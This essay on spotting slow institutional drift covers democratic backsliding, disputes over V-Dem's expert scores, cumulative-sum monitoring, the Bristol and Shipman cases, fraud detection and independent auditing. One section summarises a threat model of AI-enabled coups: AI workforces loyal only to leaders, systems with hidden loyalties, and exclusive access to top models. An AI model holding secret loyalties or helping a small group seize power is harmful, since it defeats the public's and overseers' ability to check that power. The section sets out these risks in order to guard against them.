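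In the model, a government takes every opportunity to make itself harder to vote out, and citizens decide whether to keep it or turn to a challenger. Backsliding happens in two ways. Under what Luo and Przeworski call "populism", citizens like the government so much that they knowingly give up some of their power to remove it. Under "polarization", citizens oppose the government however good or bad the challenger is, so it would lose any fair contest and can stay in office only by backsliding. Democracy is safe when citizens find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive, because the government can then hope to win fairly and citizens are still willing to remove it. Even then, citizens must let a more appealing government gain some security in office.

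The club members may be in the first situation. They know that the treasurer has the only bank card, and they would rather have her with the card than anyone else without it, so an outside reviewer who reported this would tell them nothing new. On this model, the reviewer would do better to ask whether the members could still remove her as easily as they could five years ago than whether each step was lawful. That comparison has a fixed baseline even where no rule limits the treasurer's power. The reviewer would still not know how much security is too much, because some is needed on Luo and Przeworski's account.

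Other theorists give uncertainty a central role. In one theory, a leader with authoritarian aims starts with mild steps so that citizens take longer to work out what he intends. In a rival theory, he starts with a severe step to lower expectations, then looks better by comparison. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested both theories with 4,234 Americans. Each respondent read about a fictional governor who shared their party and policy views, and could vote to recall him at several points. Respondents removed him sooner when the severe violations came first than when the same violations came in rising order of severity.

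This is better evidence on gradual change than the penny-jar studies, since Yeung registered the plan in advance and used a much larger sample. But it doesn't show that people fail to notice such change. A respondent who sees the worst act first has a strong reason to vote for removal immediately, while one who sees a mild act first may notice it and sensibly wait to see what the governor does next. Mixing mild and severe violations in no particular order may have protected the governor as much as steadily increasing their severity did. Most respondents were eventually willing to remove him, though they had an advantage over real voters because Yeung described each violation plainly.

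Opposition groups often disagree about whether democracy is eroding. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and argues that incremental abuses divide and disorient a leader's opponents. Foreign observers have the same trouble. *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan might have become an autocrat by the end of his first term in 2007, by the end of his second in 2011, or when he became president in 2014. Without an agreed date, outsiders had no clear moment to raise the alarm. The governments of Poland and Hungary used similar ambiguity to hold off wider European censure.

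### Whether outside experts can measure the slide

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to score things like media censorship and the impartiality of officials. Five or more experts typically score each item, and the project combines the scores into indices from 0 to 1. The experts are outside the governments they rate, though most are citizens or residents of the country.

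V-Dem's scores show a modest worldwide decline in democracy since the early 2010s. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgement to record, and found hardly any. Ruling parties had been losing elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' shares of votes and seats had if anything fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They seriously tried to get around it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend.

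Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic. They doubt the global trend, because the experts may have become stricter. If alarming news coverage affects all the experts at once, then:

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

The scores alone cannot separate the two terms. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for harsh or lenient individual experts, but it assumes that their standards stay the same over time. If Little and Meng are right, those standards shifted and the outside reviewers became quicker to see damage, whereas NASA's engineers grew used to it.

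V-Dem's researchers defended the scores in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), arguing that modern leaders avoid the blatant acts that are easy to count. Facts can also mislead. Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, but Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while centralising power, so a count of countries with term limits would score Turkey as improving. Several of Little and Meng's measures also set a very low bar. On one seven-point scale of electoral competition, the first five points all describe legislatures in which opposition parties hold no seats, so a government could do a lot of damage before its score dropped.

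Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs that shared pessimism had biased the experts' ratings. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined clearly on V-Dem's electoral index, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Scores for free expression fell more often than scores for elections. General pessimism should have lowered the scores more evenly, so this is decent evidence against a large bias. They also ran a much weaker test, checking whether experts had lowered their own earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any, with no tilt toward pessimism. But experts who have become stricter without realising it have no reason to revisit their old ratings, and the combination of lenient old scores and strict new ones would produce a false decline.

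In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng replied that none of the tests had directly examined the kind of bias they proposed. They also asked why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman agreed with them that the problem is much smaller than many people think.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that came closer to a direct test. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined around the world. About half had to answer a question on the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts who were asked about the global trend first gave their own country an average of 0.31, and the others gave theirs 0.35, a difference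 small enough to be due to chance. The same question made the experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep global pessimism from affecting judgments in their own field. They may be right, but one survey question is a small influence compared with ten years of headlines, which the experts in both groups had already read.

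Using the link between the experts' views of the global trend and their actual ratings, Marquardt and colleagues simulated one panel as pessimistic as the real one and another that was equally optimistic. The predicted changes in score were −0.03 for the pessimistic panel and +0.04 for the optimistic one. They call this minor, and for one country it is, but the worldwide decline in dispute is only about 0.04. A bias too small to matter for Hungary could still matter for the global average, although the two figures are not strictly comparable and the pessimists may be right.

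Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, avoided the problem by fixing the baseline. They trained a statistical model on data from before 2000, when talk of backsliding had not yet begun, to predict the experts' scores from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government. They then applied the same model, unchanged, to the years since. V-Dem's electoral index fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The model's estimates began to decline only after 2017 and fell less, from 0.553 to 0.542.

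The gap was much wider for Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries. Its average score fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022, while the average under the frozen standard kept rising until 2017. Around 2006 Freedom House reworded some of its questions and coding guidelines and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. These changes in the reviewer may explain part of the gap, and therefore some of the reported decline.

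A frozen standard has the opposite weakness, because it misses any method of gathering power that doesn't change any of the 26 facts. V-Dem has tried something similar with human judges. Since 2020 it has asked newly recruited experts to score selected dates back to 1900 as well as recent years, so that they can compare the present with more than the latest news. An outside reviewer of a company could do the same by rating its old board minutes alongside the new ones, preferably without knowing which are which.

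Outsiders can identify sudden change more easily. In its 2026 release, V-Dem lowered the United States' score on its liberal democracy index from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, about three times the next-largest drop. Even the upper end of the uncertainty range for the new score, 0.62, is far below the old score. The largest falls were in limits on the executive and freedom of expression. V-Dem's experts score elections only in election years, so anyone relying on election results would have had no new data.

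The same project's figures can also be described in alarming or reassuring terms, and both descriptions can be true. The University of Gothenburg announced that nearly a quarter of the world's nations were backsliding in 2025, while V-Dem's steering committee wrote that most countries were about as democratic as they had been in 2015.

### How a small group could take control of an AI developer

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The report names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and argues that it could happen even in an established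 democracy.

The report describes three dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, and senior figures in an AI project might use them to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

Secret loyalties require a plotter, so they are not a form of drift, but the other two could develop without one. A company might replace its staff a few at a time with AI systems that follow management's instructions, saving money each time. After some years, few people who could refuse an order would be left. Exclusive access can result from caution, because a developer that keeps its strongest model to itself on safety grounds also widens the gap between what its leaders can do and what anyone else can.

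Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing reduces the leaders' advantage but also gives more people access to a dangerous system, so a reviewer could not assume that wider access is always an improvement. Nobody has yet observed a coup of this kind, and the argument rests on reasoning about what powerful people could do. Still, an outside reviewer could apply it by recording each year who can use the strongest models, whose instructions those models follow, and how many people would have to agree before the company did something drastic.

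### Who enforces Claude's constitution

Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for Claude, its family of AI models. The document tells Claude to resist attempts to concentrate power illegitimately, including any by Anthropic. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, praises the thought behind the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". Anthropic could also retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company does. The essay criticizes OpenAI's and Google's statements of principle on much the same grounds.

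The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution to bind his successors. In England after 1688, by contrast, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for major changes to taxes and loans, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove the monarch, so both sides had reason to keep to the bargain. Anthropic's values might not survive a stock-market listing, a takeover or a change of leaders. Even if its founders kept voting control, outsiders would still depend on the founders' good intentions.

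Critics say that if Anthropic drifted, it could rewrite the standard to match its conduct, and nobody outside could stop it. A public standard at least lets outsiders keep the old version and compare it with the new one. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has drifted.

As a first step, *The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes an external board of five to seven people whose only task would be to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or the AI itself. Anthropic would contractually guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, and employees could trigger the delay by petition. The petition would give staff who noticed a problem a way around their managers, which Thiokol's engineers lacked on the night before the Challenger launch. But the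 delay would apply only to deployment, so the board could not use it to stop a small group from using a powerful model inside the company without releasing it.

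## What an outside reviewer can see, and who finds misconduct in practice

Outside review helps against drift only if the reviewers escape whatever keeps insiders from noticing it. Simple arithmetic suggests that they often can, mainly because they keep records and time passes between their visits, while being outsiders helps less than one might expect.

### A standard that loses a point a month

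Suppose a factory scores how fully its staff follow a safety procedure. The score starts at 100 and drops 1 point every month, and nobody notices a difference of 5 points or less.

| Who looks | How often | Compares the score with | Difference seen | Notices in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Monthly | Last month's score | 1 point | Never |
| Outside reviewer | Monthly | Score at her last visit | 1 point | Never |
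| Outside reviewer | Monthly | Original record | 6 points by month 6 | Month 6 |
| Outside reviewer | Yearly | Original record | 12 points | Month 12 |
| Outside reviewer | Yearly | Score at her last visit | 12 points | Month 12 |

The monthly reviewer who resets her baseline does no better than the staff, even though the factory doesn't employ her. An insider who checked against the original record every month would notice the drift in month 6, as early as any outsider.

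The yearly reviewer notices the decline even with a moving baseline, because she sees a whole year of it at once. This works only if the score falls by more than 5 points between visits. If the factory lost 0.4 points a month, she would find the score 4.8 points lower at each visit and never notice, even after it had dropped 24 points in five years. With the original record, she would notice at her second visit, when the gap was 9.6 points. Long intervals also delay discovery. In the table, the yearly reviewer learns of the decline six months later than the monthly reviewer who kept the record.

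Few organisations boil down to a single score, and many rewrite their standards along the way, so the reviewer needs the old editions too.

### Adding up small differences

Real measurements also vary by chance. Suppose the factory's monthly scores typically scatter around their true level by 5 points (one standard deviation). A reviewer who raised the alarm whenever a score was more than 5 points below standard would do so about one month in six even if nothing had changed. Quality engineers traditionally wait for a single result more than three standard deviations from the standard, which is 15 points here. This rule produces few false alarms but can miss a small decline for years.

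The cumulative-sum test, which engineers developed for production lines, adds up small differences instead of judging each one alone:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here t is the number of the observation, such as the month, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. z(t) is how far the latest result is from the fixed standard, in standard deviations, and is positive when the result is worse. The reviewer subtracts the allowance k each time, because a shortfall of that size is probably due to chance. She starts an investigation when the total reaches the threshold h. Because the total can't go below zero, good results in earlier years can't offset a later decline.

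With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a month that is one standard deviation worse than the standard adds half a point to the total. One such month would attract little notice, but eleven in a row set off the alarm. The usual advice is to set k at half the size of the change one wants to catch. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

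A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of observations before each kind of alarm:

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Judging one result at a time | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No change (wait for a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A reviewer who judges each monthly result on its own would take almost 13 years on average to catch a change of half a standard deviation. Using the cumulative sum, she would take a little over three years and have fewer false alarms. Judging each result on its own is slightly faster for large changes, so engineers often use both methods.

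These figures are for a sudden, lasting change. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, also recommends the test for gradual drift, but its advantage there can be smaller. If the factory's score fell by a steady point a month, the cumulative sum would reach its threshold in month 10, and a single score would pass the 15-point limit in month 16. With random scatter, both would happen earlier, and a single score would pass the limit in about month 11 on average, so the cumulative sum would give a few months' extra warning. That gain is larger when the score falls more slowly relative to the scatter.

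The test also needs a fixed baseline. If someone recalculated it each year from the previous year's results, every z(t) would shrink towards zero and the total might never build up.

### Bristol and Shipman

In 2003 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a test from this family to two British medical scandals. Their version adjusts for risk by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected among similar patients.

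In one scandal, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. For the public inquiry, Spiegelhalter (1999) compared Bristol's data with those of other specialist centres from 1984 to 1995. The inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more babies had died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. It also found that enough data existed from the late 1980s to raise questions, so somebody could have warned of the problem several years before it became public in 1995.

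The surgeons had reasonable explanations, such as unusually sick patients and a learning curve they would soon get past, much as the engineers who studied the shuttle's seals had theirs. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived from a London hospital in 1988, pressed the matter from inside. He wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and later collected figures himself. Although he was an employee, he could compare Bristol's practice with another hospital's.

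The other case was Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that the test could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest and before he killed most of his victims. In practice, nobody had the data it required on the death rates of individual doctors' patients. Shipman acted alone, so his case is not an example of institutional drift, but it shows how people can miss a pattern when each sees only one event, as each family saw one elderly relative die.

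A harder problem is that such a test would also flag other doctors. At the request of the Shipman inquiry, researchers at Imperial College London tried one on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. It flagged Shipman and 11 others. Many patients of those 11 had died in care homes, which probably explains their figures. If the same proportion held for all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the test would flag around 300. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports the researchers' view that a flag should lead to an audit, without recrimination. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise call the method a screening tool.

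In practice, people near Shipman caught him. In March 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring practice, who countersigned Shipman's cremation forms, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police made enquiries and closed the case within weeks. Shipman went on killing until a victim's daughter, a solicitor, recognised that her mother's will was a forgery.

### A test in routine use

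English hospitals now use a cumulative-sum test on deaths in maternity care. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced it after an investigation of failings in East Kent. The system counts stillbirths at term and deaths of full-term babies in their first 28 days, because poor care often contributes to these deaths and hospitals record them consistently, according to NHS England's *Annex 4*. The test looks for a death rate twice the national rate.

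The formula uses counts, so its allowance is the expected number of deaths divided by the natural logarithm of 2. A unit with one expected death every two months has an allowance of about 0.72 a month. One death in a month raises its total by 0.28, two deaths raise it by 1.28, and a month with no deaths lowers it by 0.72.

An amber alarm has an average run length of 20, and a red one has 100. With monthly data, a unit whose care was no worse than average would get an amber alarm by chance about once in 20 months. Across 120 such units, there would be about six false ambers and one false red every month. NHS England describes the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence that the result is not due to chance, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of alarms that are real. If only two or three units in the country had a true doubling, most amber alarms would be false.

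NHS England also says the system would have given signals at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious incidents later came to light. That is encouraging, but these units were already known to have failed, and the announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms elsewhere.

A unit that gets a signal must carry out a safety check within eight working days and share what it has done with regional and national teams. But the unit's own leaders do the check. NHS England's *Annex 3* adds that the chart resets after a signal even if the problem remains, so a board that looks only at the latest point could wrongly conclude that the problem has been solved.

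Using a national rate as the baseline helps reveal drift in one hospital, but if every unit got worse together, the expected number of deaths would rise with the actual number and no chart would give a signal. A comparison with peers therefore works best alongside a written standard that doesn't depend on their performance.

### What newcomers change

A chart can show drift only if someone is counting the right thing. Much drift is in how people argue and what they accept as a good reason, and an outsider has to help with that by listening and asking questions. Experiments on newcomers to small groups give some idea of whether this works.

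Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2009. Harvard Business Review's *Why Diverse Teams Are Smarter* (2022) describes how three members of the same fraternity or sorority read a detective's interviews about a murder and discussed who had done it. After five minutes, a fourth student joined them, from their own house or a different one. Groups joined by someone from a different house were more likely to name the right suspect, although they felt less sure of their answer and thought they had worked together less well.

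Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (2009) reports that the outsiders' presence changed how the others behaved, even though the outsiders had not asked tougher questions or brought new information. A member who agreed with the outsider risked seeming disloyal to his friends, so he took care to argue for his view on its merits, and the rest of the group worked harder to settle the disagreement.

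If this carries over to organisations, a reviewer may help before she finds anything, because staff have to explain to her what they no longer explain to one another. A friendly, comfortable review would then be a slightly bad sign. But the students were solving a puzzle that had a correct answer, with all the evidence on paper and no jobs at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider would get a group to reconsider something it had accepted for years.

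The evidence on whether the newcomer has to be different is mixed. In a field experiment, *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, existing staff rated new colleagues with a different educational background as less cooperative and less competent, though they performed as well as other recruits. Teams that received a newcomer reflected more on their own work than teams that received nobody, but whether the newcomer's background was unusual made little difference. *Membership Matters* followed 22 small groups over time. Groups that hosted a temporary guest or had other changes in attendance did better than stable groups at a task about their own internal processes, which is close to what a review for drift requires, but no better at other tasks.

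An organisation could combine inside and outside perspectives by sending staff to work elsewhere temporarily. In 2000, Deborah Gruenfeld and two colleagues tested a similar arrangement by having some members leave their group for a time to work with another. After they returned, everyone in the group produced more unique ideas than before, but the group was less likely to use the returning members' ideas when it wrote an essay together. Staff lent to a regulator for six months may therefore see more when they return, but their colleagues may listen to them less.

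Outsiders also depend on what the organisation shows them. *Group composition and decision making* describes another murder mystery, this time with groups of three. Groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit when every member had all the evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when each member held clues that the others lacked. People who know one another are therefore better at pooling facts that are scattered among them, as facts are in most organisations.

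### Who finds fraud

Field data on who detects misconduct point firmly to people who deal with the organisation every day. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
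|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |

External auditors found fewer frauds than were discovered by accident, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited externally. The frauds the auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000, compared with less than $140,000 for frauds found through tips.

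Some tips come from outsiders, however. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, and some others were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore account for roughly 24% of all cases, and tips from customers, vendors and other outside parties for about 15%, which is about seven times as many frauds as the external auditors uncovered. These outsiders had no mandate to review anything. They noticed a wrong invoice or a request for a bribe because they received it themselves.

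ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from the organisation, such as false billing or stolen stock. Drift toward misconduct often benefits the organisation, at least for a while, and colleagues who take part in a practice have less reason to report it than colleagues who watch someone steal. Falsified financial statements are closer to this drift, but they appear in only 6% of the cases.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds by large American companies themselves between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Auditors did much better than in ACFE's data, probably because many of these frauds were in the accounts they were checking. They still exposed fewer than journalists, who had no inside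 access.

In 82% of the cases where the employee who blew the whistle was named, that employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law lets a whistleblower claim part of the money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in industries without much government business. Some insiders evidently know about fraud and stay silent when they have nothing to gain from speaking.

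### Why tips lead, and what audits prevent

Insiders have far more opportunities to notice misconduct than outside reviewers do. Employees at a 1,000-person company work a total of about 220,000 days a year. Five auditors who visit for three weeks work 75 days, which they spend on a sample of documents that staff have prepared. In ACFE's data, employees' tips exposed about twelve times as many frauds as external audits did. If this hypothetical company is at all typical, employees had roughly 3,000 times as many days to notice fraud, so auditors exposed far more frauds per day worked. But auditors are looking for errors, while most employees are just doing their jobs.

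A tip can also draw on knowledge that was never written down. For example, a warehouse worker may know that a lorry came back full even though the auditor has a signed delivery note.

Defenders of auditing reply that a count of detected frauds leaves out those that never happened because someone expected an audit. ACFE's figures are at least consistent with this. The median loss was $74,000 at organisations that used surprise audits and $149,000 at those that didn't, and the frauds lasted 8 months rather than 16. But better-run organisations probably have both more audits and less fraud. All 18 controls in the report, including employee support programmes, are associated with lower losses, so it is hard to credit the reduction to any one of them.

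An experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), is much better evidence. It covered more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. In some villages the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% and told people in advance. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had actually cost. Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points where an audit was certain. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves made little difference on average. So audits can prevent a good deal of theft that would never appear in a count of what they detect, and local people don't always monitor better than outside auditors.

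But deterrence works on people who know they are doing wrong. The Indonesian officials who inflated a bill for gravel knew an auditor would object. Staff who have drifted without noticing don't think they have anything to hide, so the prospect of an audit won't change their conduct unless it leads them to recheck the original standard. An outside reviewer therefore mostly has to find this kind of drift or prompt the staff to find it.

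Low detection by auditors could also partly reflect their familiarity with clients. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors at a time of intense suspicion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the rise in exposed frauds among those clients to estimate that normally only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They could not separate the effect of new auditors from the effect of extra suspicion. Detection also depends on who pays the auditor.

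Some organisations get a fresh review without hiring anyone, by rotating jobs or making staff take holidays so that a colleague has to work on the same books. That colleague is still an insider, and is new only to that job. ACFE found a median fraud loss of $65,000 where such a rule existed and $128,000 where it did not. As with surprise audits, the comparison doesn't prove that the rule caused the lower loss. ACFE also lists an employee's refusal to take holidays among the warning signs with the highest losses.

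### Conditions that favour the outside reviewer

The evidence supports six conditions, though some more firmly than others.

1. The organisation has a written standard, and the reviewer can get every dated edition of it, with the name of whoever approved each change. Without this, she can only measure drift from the point at which she arrived.
2. Someone other than the managers under review keeps the records, including those from days when nothing went wrong, which the Challenger commission needed to see the effect of cold.
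3. The reviewer can compare the organisation with similar ones. Bristol's results looked like bad luck until someone set them beside those of other units. A small industry with few firms gives a weak comparison, and a whole industry can drift together.
4. Visits are far enough apart for change to build up between them. The right interval depends on how fast practice changes, and a year is no magic number. Routine data can cover the time between visits and help to decide where the reviewer goes next, an approach that Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, discuss under the name of risk-based inspection.
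5. The reviewer knows the work well enough to tell a harmful departure from a harmless one. Any statistician could have produced the list of 12 doctors, but it took some knowledge of general practice to think of care homes.
6. Employees, customers and suppliers can reach the reviewer without going through management. When whistleblowers in ACFE's cases did not use a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor, who may be part of the problem.

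Expertise has the least direct evidence of the conditions. It is also the most likely to conflict with freshness, since people usually acquire it by working in the same trade as the insiders and learning to accept the same things. A team can reduce the conflict by pairing a specialist with someone from another field, such as a nurse with an aviation inspector on a hospital review. None of the newcomer experiments tested such a pair on a real organisation.

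Long gaps between visits make it harder for people to talk to the reviewer. An employee who becomes worried in March will not wait until the reviewer returns in December, and by then she may have accepted her colleagues' explanation or left. The line for reporting concerns therefore has to stay open all year, and someone outside the organisation has to read the reports.

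## Access and independence

Outside reviewers have to see what an organisation does and stay independent enough to judge it and report what they find. These needs conflict because the surest way to learn more about an organisation is to spend more time with its people, which can weaken a reviewer's independence. The clearest record of this conflict comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside several of the largest American banks. Research on hospitals, company boards and auditors helps explain what went wrong there.

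### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months, for about a week at a time. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

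Among patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Hospitals do not seem to have turned sicker people away during inspections, since the number of admissions didn't change and the patients were similar. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates produced a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffles. The effect is still small and imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that year-round vigilance could prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals, but the study's margin of error for those hospitals would allow anything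 from about 300 to 7,000.

An unannounced inspection surprises staff only on the first morning. Staff know when inspectors are in the building, as AcademyHealth points out, and hospitals often train them in "survey readiness". A reviewer who assumes that what she sees during the rest of the week is ordinary conduct will therefore judge the organisation somewhat too kindly.

An inspector may also be unable to tell that care is better during her visit. Patients were more likely to survive in inspection weeks, but Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement barely showed up in the things inspectors look at. Infections picked up in hospital, for example, were about as common in inspection weeks as in other weeks. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert. An inspector with a checklist would have recorded much the same result in either kind of week.

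Nobody retrained the doctors when the inspectors arrived, so if care improved within days and slipped back soon afterwards, the staff already knew how to provide better care. This fits Schneier's account of people who know about a lapse more closely than Vaughan's account of people who have stopped seeing it. The Joint Commission told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals should find out what they do differently during inspection weeks and do it all year. That may be hard, because the study did not identify what changed and people may be unable to stay on their best behaviour for that long.

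A reviewer who wants to see ordinary conduct has roughly two choices. She can use records from the weeks when nobody visited, as the researchers did with insurance data, but she will learn only what somebody wrote down. Or she can stay until the staff stop behaving differently around her, but by then she will know them well, which may make her less independent.

### When outside directors know too little

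Economists have long disagreed about whether outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, improve company performance. Simply comparing companies can't settle the question, because successful companies may choose different boards. After the Enron scandal, new American rules forced many companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affected performance.

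With more outside directors, performance improved at companies where information was easy to obtain and got worse where it was hard to obtain. Duchin and colleagues judged the difficulty by looking at stock analysts, reasoning that a company is hard to understand if few analysts follow it and their forecasts are poor or conflicting. In an earlier draft, they explain that well-informed directors can keep managers in check, but poorly informed ones may push the company in an unprofitable direction. A new director of a supermarket chain can compare its prices and margins with those of its rivals before her first meeting. At a company with one experimental drug, she depends on what its scientists decide to show her, and she may vote to cancel the wrong trial. In a 2008 version, Duchin and colleagues found that companies put together their boards as if they understood that outsiders are less useful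 where information is hard to obtain.

Profit is a poor measure of whether anyone is catching drift, since a director who stops a lucrative fraud may lower the year's results. But the finding about information probably applies to drift too. A reviewer who doesn't understand the work can miss a serious departure and object to a harmless one. Adding independent people to an organisation that is hard to understand may fail to improve oversight, or even weaken it, unless they also get the means to understand it.

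### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Ordinarily, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

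The researchers checked the ordinary audits by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings at the same places. For soot and dust in boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

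Many auditors had apparently not taken the readings. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, or about $800 at the time. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices an auditor who took honest samples would lose money on each visit, while one known for leniency could expect more customers.

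For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced and typically came ten days after the audit.
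4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one that had hired it directly. The drop therefore did not happen only because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

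About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, and a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the drop depends partly on extremely high readings at a few of the other plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

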